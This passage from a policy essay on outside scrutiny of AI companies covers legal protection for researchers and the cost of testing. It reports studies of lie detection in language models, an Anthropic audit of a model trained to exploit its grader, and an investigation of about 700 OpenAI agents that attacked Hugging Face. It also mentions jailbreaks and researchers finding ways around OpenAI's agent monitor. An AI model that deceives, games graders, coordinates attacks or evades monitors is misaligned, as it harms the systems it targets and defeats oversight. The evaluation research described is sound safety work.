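In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that invite hackers to report flaws in firms' systems, published the closest thing to an industry standard, a safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Firms that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support the researcher if somebody else sues. The promise covers only systems that the firm owns or controls, so a researcher testing a bank's chatbot might need a second promise from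 the company that supplies the model. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but doesn't name any firm that has adopted the safe harbor.

AI companies have mostly kept their own programs for outside testing. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI chooses outside testers through an application process and decides what to commission from them, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy covers tests whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability, and the company asks researchers to give notice before revealing one. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. Advance notice is reasonable for a working jailbreak, which other people could use before the company fixes it, but the policy fits other research badly. A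 study of whether a model gives women worse medical advice than men might find no vulnerability to report, and the researchers would not know whether the policy protected them.

### The failed request for a copyright exemption

Researchers also sought legal protection. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and security researchers already have one. In 2023 the office received a petition for another exemption, to cover research on the "trustworthiness" of AI, including bias.

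Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, who co-wrote the safe-harbor paper, argued for the exemption in August 2024 alongside an advocacy group for security research. They wanted it to cover more than security and safety, according to Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024). The Department of Justice and members of Congress also wrote to the Office calling for legal protection for AI research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, supported an exemption modeled on the one for security research.

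The Office refused that October. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the Office's head, attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms rather than to Section 1201. She thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. An official told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgment on the research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

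Researchers lost the case, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office named three common techniques that do not by themselves violate Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits on queries. A company that threatened to sue under the statute over any of these would now have a weak claim. But it could still close the account or sue for breach of contract, as LinkedIn did to hiQ. Breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal.

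Perlmutter's reasoning seems right, because an exemption from a copyright statute can't make a company keep serving a customer. A legislature would have to pass a law requiring that. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre) pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not research on AI safety. Britain is reforming its Computer Misuse Act, but the proposed defense would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about security research. The U.S. Copyright Office is taking written comments on its next round of exemptions, which would run from October 2027 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*).

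### What the testing itself costs

Testing a model with short questions through a paid account is cheap. In 2025, Anthropic's program for outside researchers offered about $1,000 in free API credits. If each query cost one cent, that would pay for 100,000 queries, more than enough to detect the one-point gap in the earlier hiring example.

The same $1,000 grant buys little testing when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by browsing websites or writing and running code. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine sets of such tasks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. At that rate, the grant would cover about 540 runs. If an examiner split them evenly between two models that succeed about half the time, the smallest difference in success rate they could reliably detect would be about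 12 percentage points.

Some evaluators get far more. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, received $400,000 in credits. Applicants without contacts may get nothing. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helps, and that company programs often don't tell applicants they have been rejected.

Falling prices reduce some of the cost of outside testing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold each year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. If the agent tests followed the average trend, reproducing the same scores would cost about $3,100 after one year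 and $240 after two.

An examiner who wants to test the newest model doesn't get that saving. Epoch's estimate tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while the examiner has to pay whatever the newest model's owner charges. Better models also need harder tests. If every model solves tasks that take a person an hour, the examiner has to move on to tasks that would take a day or a week.

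The cost of running an AI agent grows faster than the length of its task, because at each step the agent usually rereads everything it has done so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a task of 100 steps requires reading about 5 million tokens in total, and one of 200 steps requires about 20 million. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, doubling the length raises the bill from about $50 to $200. Companies often charge less for text that the model has already processed, which reduces both bills, but the cost still grows faster than the length.

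Detecting a five-point difference between two models takes about 3,200 runs if each model succeeds half the time. These runs would cost about $5,900 at the leaderboard's average price, and $640,000 at $200 a run. The examiner may also need to know how people perform on the same tasks. Paying one professional $100 an hour to attempt a two-day task costs $1,600.

### Replacing access with data or computing power

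An examiner who can't get more access might be able to buy more queries or a larger computer instead. Goyal and colleagues developed a way to measure how well this works. They simulated the examiner with a probe, a small neural network that they trained on cases where they already knew the right answer. They then varied three resources:

- Access ranged from a model's final answers, through its raw scores, to its inner layers.
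- Data meant the number of queries, or of recorded replies, that the probe could learn from.
- Computing power meant the size of the probe.

They trained probes 64 times for each combination of access and data and recorded how well the probes performed. They then plotted access against data and drew level curves, like contour lines on a map, through the combinations that performed equally well. If a curve passes through both "many queries, little access" and "few queries, much access", the examiner can trade one resource for the other. If the curves run parallel to the data axis, extra queries don't improve the audit.

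An outsider measuring the gap between two groups can compensate for a lack of inside access by using a larger probe. Enlarging the probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, about as much as sending more queries did and far more than looking inside the classifier did. Access to the classifier's internals helped mainly when the examiner had plenty of queries but only a small probe to analyze them.

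Goyal and colleagues scored their other two tasks by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply, with ties counting as half. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

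The second task was to catch a dishonest owner who reports a program's answer to a different case. Goyal and colleagues made this difficult by having the owner use the most similar case that got the opposite result with about the same confidence. Yes-or-no answers alone left the AUROC at about 0.50, no better than chance, so queries could not replace access here. Most of the improvement from inner layers came from the last layer, which added 0.06, and the first, which added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps information about the case that later layers have lost. Beyond about 100 queries per program, more data made little difference.

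### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used four real language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave the wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table shows the average AUROC.

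| What the examiner sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company worried about its secrets could therefore reveal only the layer nearest the output and still give the examiner nearly the full benefit, at least for this task.

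How well extra transcripts could replace access to a model's hidden layers also depended on the model. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma. For Mistral's model, extra transcripts could replace the hidden layers, and deeper layers kept adding information. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

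The probe did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in its training data, and its average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In some of these cases, a model denied knowing an answer because the user had said they meant harm. In others, it made a false claim about itself. If suspicion scores follow bell curves, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest replies catches about 95 percent of lies at an AUROC of 0.99 and about 15 percent at 0.67.

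More data and access did not always improve lie detection. For one kind of lie, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts did no better than guessing, and access to the hidden layers slightly reduced their accuracy. Goyal and colleagues suspect the probes had learned to recognize the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. This is a serious problem for a real examiner, who doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for and has no labeled examples.

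Even the better detector would raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare. If 1 reply in 1,000 is a lie, then among 100,000 replies it would catch 95 of the 100 lies but also flag about 5,000 honest replies. Someone would have to check all the flagged replies by other means.

The experiments demonstrate the method well, but the exchange rates are too specific to put into a contract or a law. Two of the three tasks used toy programs. The experiments represented computing power with probes of at most 200,000 parameters, which an ordinary laptop can train, so the results provide little evidence about what an examiner could do with a large computing budget, such as searching automatically for jailbreaks. Other methods might also get more out of the same access.

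### The argument for looking inside

Casper and colleagues' case against relying on black-box access need not conflict with Goyal and colleagues' result on group gaps. A group gap is an average, while Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with rare failures and hidden abilities, which an examiner might never see in ordinary answers.

An examiner with access to a model's internals can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the answer, and so search for jailbreaks much more efficiently than by trial and error. The examiner can also fine-tune the model, which can bring out dangerous knowledge it has learned to withhold, and test it separately from the filters around it, which would show whether the model or a filter caused a refusal.

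A 2025 experiment at Anthropic tested the argument by planting a flaw in a language model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained the model to seek high marks from the automated grader used in its training, even where the grader rewarded odd features that users would not want, such as chocolate in recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what the flaw was. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send queries, as a paying customer would, and did not find it.

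The result supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams is a small sample. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also had both the model's weights and its training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether they needed the weights or could have found the objective by searching the data alone. A company could allow that search without giving them the model.

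Companies and evaluators often describe such access arrangements vaguely. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promises some evaluators free access and calls for "appropriate" access, but it does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make the term more precise.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
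| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A large improvement in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

In this scheme, grey-box access can include some of a model's hidden layers, so AL2 would have provided most of what the lie detectors used. The successful teams in Anthropic's experiment had something closer to AL3. The levels describe access but don't require anyone to give it. Charnock and colleagues also match AL1 to the code's phrase "best practice", so a company could use that flattering label for the least access on the scale.

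Deeper access creates risks for the company. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to defeat those filters, and a leak of that knowledge would help criminals. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design. The company's staff also have to set up and supervise the work, which takes time they may not have just before a release.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and an employee who handles all the evaluator's requests. An evaluator could also test a model's internals through a controlled interface, without holding the weights. The proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them comes mainly from banks, regulators and other settings with different kinds of secrets. Charnock and colleagues concede that some of the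 technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably on large models.

### Models that outsiders can't use

None of these methods help with a model that outsiders can't access at all. In late June 2026, the most powerful models inside AI companies were not for sale at any price, according to *Model access for third-parties*. Anthropic had given its Mythos models to selected technology and infrastructure organizations for cyber defense. The US government had begun to restrict who could use the strongest models, and *Policy Pulse* reported that month that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was under the same limits as Mythos 5.

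The essay's author calls the difference between what employees and outsiders can use a "model access gap" and lists five causes, starting with the one likely to matter most:

1. The company never releases the model.
2. It releases the model months after its own staff begin using it.
3. Safeguards restrict customers but not employees.
4. Outsiders can't afford the model or run into limits on how much they can use it.
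5. Outsiders can't fine-tune the model for their own work.

The author mainly worries that outside safety researchers will fall behind. Getting new models a few months late matters little when models improve slowly, but it matters more if AI speeds up AI research. In one forecast that the essay cites, the best models of February 2029 make software research 84 times faster, while models three months older make it 9 times faster. By May, those figures are 1,700 and 84. With the same three-month delay, the gap between insiders and outsiders grows from about ninefold to twentyfold. The author expects these figures to overstate the problem, because AI would speed up most outsiders' work less than it speeds up programming. They also come from a forecast of very rapid progress, and the gap would be much smaller if progress were steadier.

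Several readers disagreed with parts of the argument. One asked how companies could keep increasing their revenue without selling better models. The author replied that they could find more customers for existing models or show new ones privately to investors, but saw only about a 10 percent chance that the models of mid-2026 would be the last on general sale. The author also doubted that safeguards would be a major obstacle, because they had heard no complaints from safety researchers. Some safety researchers then disagreed in the comments. One, whose team studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, said that safeguards against cyberattacks had become "a huge issue".

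Another reader distinguished between using a model to do research and studying the model itself. The essay is mainly about using models. An examiner who wants to study one needs things like access to its internals and the ability to fine-tune it, which a cheap subscription to the newest model doesn't provide. But early access matters to examiners too. Without it, they can't warn anyone about a flaw before release, or check a model that only the company's own staff use.

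It is also unclear what outsiders could do to qualify for access. Senior employees at AI companies told the author that better security was the most promising step. But Mythos went to organizations with critical systems to defend, and their security was not necessarily the best. A small research group could pay for a security certificate and still not get access.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether evaluators should disclose what access they have. A METR employee wrote that its reports always state which version of a model it tested, but that what else it could reveal would depend on its agreement with the company. The essay's author thought it reasonable for METR not to disclose special access, because other groups would then press the companies for the same treatment, and outsiders depend on the companies' goodwill. Another commenter objected that this was making the companies'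 arguments for them, since a company can easily refuse a request. The objection seems stronger, because outsiders can't press for better access if they don't know what anyone has received. Some of this information did come out in the discussion. METR had said publicly that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, while Apollo, another evaluator, had no access to a version of Fable without its restrictions on AI research.

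## Evaluators invited inside AI companies

An examiner needs an AI company's invitation to see the models it keeps for its own staff or the records of what its AI agents have done. The company supplies access, data and computing power that no outsider could buy, and in return it influences who evaluates it, what they study and what they publish.

Companies also gain from inviting outside evaluators, who may notice problems that staff have missed. A reassuring result is more convincing when it comes from an outsider, unless people suspect that the company could have blocked a bad one.

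### OpenAI's invitation after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated an attack over several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to study the agents' behavior. The table lists the terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

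| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Two days planned, six in the end |
| Period covered | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI |
| Scope | Seven specific questions |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 of their messages and files |
| Fee | None |
| Computing power | About $400,000 in free API credits |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except the general scope and terms of the work |
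| Agents' reasoning | No more than 30 excerpts in the original words |

The credits were worth 400 times the $1,000 that Anthropic's program for outside researchers offered in 2025. They averaged about $300 per transcript, so a $1,000 grant would have covered about three. The evaluators needed so many credits because the transcripts were extremely long. To read all of them in six days, each person would have had to finish 72 a day, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. METR warns that those agents were often unreliable.

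Free credits also cost OpenAI only what it spends to run the model, which is presumably less than what it charges customers. An examiner it hadn't chosen would have to pay the full $400,000.

The researchers got the extra four days because they kept finding gaps. In their first report to OpenAI, they questioned how the company had put the datasets together, and OpenAI invited them back to clear this up and run more experiments. They described their second set of data as incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller one. OpenAI may have been generous partly to avoid a public report that called the data incomplete. The day before the first visit, METR had also published its own account of what an investigation like this requires, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work. But the researchers could only ask OpenAI for the missing records, while a litigant could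 have asked a judge to order the company to produce them.

The limits on scope probably mattered more than the limits on data. The scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, its plans to prevent another one, some earlier incidents during training, and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an owner to explain and justify its conduct. The investigation explained the agents' conduct in detail, but a regulator could not learn from it whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. OpenAI published its own report on the incident, which the researchers did not see before publication or check.

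There were practical reasons to keep the scope narrow, since three people had only six days and OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation. Asking more questions might have made all the answers worse.

The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. A rival could learn something from a model's raw reasoning, but further excerpts seem unlikely to have revealed much more than the first 30. Readers can't check the paraphrases, and in some places the researchers themselves were unsure what the original words meant. The researchers did mark every paraphrase, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

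### Money, access and future invitations

Besides influencing redactions, OpenAI commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, METR says that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". METR still stands by its substantive claims and conclusions, and says that OpenAI was very forthcoming with answers and data.

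An examiner can depend on an algorithm's owner in three ways. If it lives on the owner's fees, it may soften its findings to keep them. It also depends on the owner for access, because it can analyze only what the owner hands over. Finally, it may depend on the owner for future invitations, even if it has already received everything it needs for the current report.

Refusing fees from AI companies removes only an evaluator's financial dependence on them. METR is funded by donations, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it would survive if OpenAI never worked with it again. Free credits are a partial exception, since they replace money METR would otherwise have to raise. But they can't pay salaries, and METR loses little by giving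 them up when a project ends.

Dependence on future invitations can affect an examiner that has no interest in money at all. Suppose an evaluator expects four more invitations, each leading to an investigation as valuable to the public as the current one. A harsh passage in the current report would lower the chance of each invitation from 90 percent to 70 percent. The expected loss is

4 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.8 investigations

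An evaluator that cared only about the public would leave the passage out unless it was worth at least 80 percent as much as a whole investigation. Each omission might be the right decision, but readers would then receive a series of reports that were all milder than the evidence, with no way to tell by how much.

How serious this is depends on whether harsh passages reduce invitations, and METR's record suggests that they have done it little harm. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and provided little evidence about risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much more access than before. If a harsh passage lowers the chance of an invitation by only two percentage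 points, the expected loss in the example is 0.08 investigations, and few important findings would be worth omitting to avoid it.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders can't see the passages that METR did leave out. METR is also the best-known evaluator in the field, so a company that dropped it after a critical report would have to explain why, a protection that a new evaluator lacks. In Galanter's terms, METR has become a repeat player, with at least eight published assessments of Anthropic's models, reports and safeguards between October 2025 and November 2026. It gains experience and a reputation to protect, but it loses a one-shotter's freedom from reprisals.

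Outside critics doubt that access and good intentions are enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title. A thousand transcripts aren't evidence about an incident unless the examiner knows how they were selected. METR and Redwood had to go back to OpenAI to settle that question. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for US public radio, describes doubts about both the independence of evaluators and the state of their science. The doubts about the science would remain even if every evaluator were independent.

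### METR at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic was much larger, at roughly 140 working days of staff time compared with 18 on the premises at OpenAI. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR again took no payment and used free tokens mostly to analyze data.

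METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It printed a table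 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Labeling the gaps in this way is much better than hiding them, because readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers might have been able to rely on METR's account if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, but they most need to see the evidence for themselves when experts could disagree about what it means.

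Anthropic's reason for secrecy deserves some weight, even from people who care only about safety. Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down, and publishing the methods that made Anthropic faster would help its rivals speed up. But the same cuts also protect Anthropic's profits, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular cut served. METR can. It previously reviewed the cuts Anthropic had made to one of Anthropic's own reports and found them justified on balance (METR, 2025). In November 2026, however, Anthropic cut text that METR had written.

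The assessment also produced the best available example of how inside access helps. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR could read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

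Anthropic's public wording was not false, and the private version also described its central estimate as more likely to be too high than too low. But an outsider with only the public document could not have known how close the figure was to the threshold. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the same redaction rights over this review and did not prevent METR from publishing the disagreement.

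Brinsa complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence, and some legislators agree. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic in November for the unredacted report. The two sides exchanged letters on December 4 under the title *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the report or the missing information. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy on those terms by December 11.

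Byrne is asking for something like a protective order, which seems reasonable. Anthropic says it fears helping other AI developers, but members of Parliament don't develop AI, so the remaining risk is that they or their staff leak the report. A parliamentary committee is also the kind of forum Bovens had in mind, and it currently can't test the answers it receives.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would bring in embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to staff. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing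 models and their safeguards.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. No donor-funded evaluator is likely to match that. METR raised $71 million in six months, and that money has to cover its work on every company it studies.

Unlike METR, Accenture accepts payment from the company it evaluates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said a system with pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, and it could hardly wait for a system that doesn't exist yet. But the arrangement is about as independent as most algorithm audits, in which the algorithm's owner chooses and pays the auditor.

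Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt Claude, which may be a larger conflict of interest than the fee. Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would be trained on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe for some of the businesses adopting it, they would be damaging a product their colleagues sell. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, because of this sort of conflict.

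A defender of the arrangement could reply that Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's approval. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic's entire $200 million a year went to Accenture, that would be about 0.3 percent of its revenue. A small evaluator with one big client would be far more dependent. Accenture also isn't tied to a single AI company. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic.

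These replies have some force, but the evaluators work for Faculty, and their jobs may depend heavily on this one contract even if Accenture's survival doesn't. The partnership with OpenAI makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also gives Anthropic more reason to worry about leaks. The replies also don't apply to the business of selling Claude, which could become worth far more than the evaluation work.

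Unlike METR, Accenture will be there continuously if the partnership goes as planned, so it should not have to wait for an invitation each time something goes wrong. How much this helps depends on the contract, and it would help little if the company could dismiss Accenture at short notice.

OpenAI, by contrast, plans to let outside groups test its models during training, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). This could solve a problem with testing just before a release, when evaluators may have less than a week and the company has already committed to a date. A flaw found halfway through training is easier to fix, and evaluators have time to check that the fix worked. OpenAI has also invited outsiders to test its defenses. An employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks looking for ways around the system OpenAI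 uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in October 2026. A METR employee had found similar weaknesses at Anthropic in March 2026.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence". On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report was based partly on accounts from two people familiar with the private negotiations.

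The companies' positions seem to have shifted during the talks. According to Stan's summary of the Reuters story, both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its work. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. With firms that are new to its models, it reserves the right to review and approve their reports until they know the models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. Its usual practice is to take out confidential details, and evaluators may disclose that it has made large cuts.

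A right to approve an evaluator's report gives a company more control than a right to redact it. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model cheats on 8 percent of tests because of a new training method. A company with a right of approval could keep the finding out of the report. A company with only a right to redact could remove the percentage and the method. The public would still learn that the model sometimes cheats, but could not judge whether the problem was serious or whether the company had caused it.

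Anthropic's cuts to METR's report, published three weeks after the Reuters story, show how much a company can remove under a right to redact. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, so Anthropic arguably kept Amodei's promise about key findings, but that promise still let it remove most of the best evidence. A promise of editorial freedom therefore protects less than it seems to unless it also covers the evidence behind a finding. Anthropic's distinction between old and new partners is also awkward. Checking the work of a firm that might misread the data makes some sense, but Faculty would presumably count as new, so the evaluator that Anthropic pays would also have the least freedom to publish.

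The companies' main worry, according to Reuters, is that people working inside one AI company could carry its secrets to another. This is plausible because an embedded evaluator might learn which training methods worked and which failed, and would keep that knowledge after leaving. A person with knowledge of past dealings also told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, knowing how much computing power went into a model helps a safety researcher predict what the next model will do, but it also helps a competitor plan.

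Evaluators know they are a possible source of leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and shares what it knows about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names. In August, it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models, and that the same attackers or others had later probed its systems. METR believes that neither attack reached anything sensitive, but an AI company might still doubt that a nonprofit can protect the company's secrets as well as the company can.

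One safeguard under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. How much this would restrict evaluations depends on whether the rule applies to individuals or to whole organizations. METR began its work at Anthropic on August 12, before its investigators made their last visit to OpenAI on August 15 and 16. A rule for individuals would have required METR to use different people for each project. A rule for organizations would have forced it to delay or abandon one project. Because the field has so few experienced evaluators, companies would soon have run out of people to invite under that rule.

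Another proposal would have company employees observe the embedded teams as they work. Cybergenetics made a similar demand of Corey Pickett's expert. Observers would hinder evaluators more inside an AI company, where much of the evidence comes from conversations. An engineer who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to tell an evaluator with a colleague listening. Limits on what evaluators can copy or take away would protect the company's documents without discouraging employees from speaking openly.

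### Personal ties and rival companies

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics have attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. The field is small, and many of its members have worked together. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and the founders of both had worked at OpenAI.

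Such ties could bias an evaluator in either direction. Someone who entered the field because they feared AI might exaggerate a danger, while someone with friends at the company might play it down. The ties also have an innocent explanation, since most people who know how to test a frontier model learned by helping to build one. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any remaining conflicts in its reports. This is sensible, but a shared outlook is harder to disclose than a financial stake. The choice of Accenture shows that hiring evaluators from outside the field avoids this problem but creates another.

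AI companies could also examine each other. Each already has the experts, computers and tests, doesn't need to be paid for the work, and has a commercial reason to look hard for flaws. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, but gave fewer wrong answers as a result. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies also came close to a formal agreement on such tests before the recent series of cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology.

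Each company learned something that its own staff might not have wanted to publish. But companies are least likely to show their training methods or unreleased models to a competitor, so this kind of testing is likely to stay close to what a paying customer can do. The two companies might also go easy on each other, because if OpenAI published a damaging report on Claude, Anthropic could publish one on ChatGPT. They would have even less reason to draw attention to a flaw that their models share.

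## Ways to pay for scrutiny and choose who does it

An AI company that invites evaluators usually decides who they are, what they may see and whether to invite them back. Reformers have proposed letting a regulator or board make some of those decisions, or making them by lottery. Evaluators would then depend less on the company and more on whoever runs the new system.

### The Gujarat experiment

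The best evidence comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Beginning in 1996, a court-imposed scheme required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system. Of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 chosen at random followed new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones.

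| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees (about $480) | 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team repeated a random 20 percent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees ran from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

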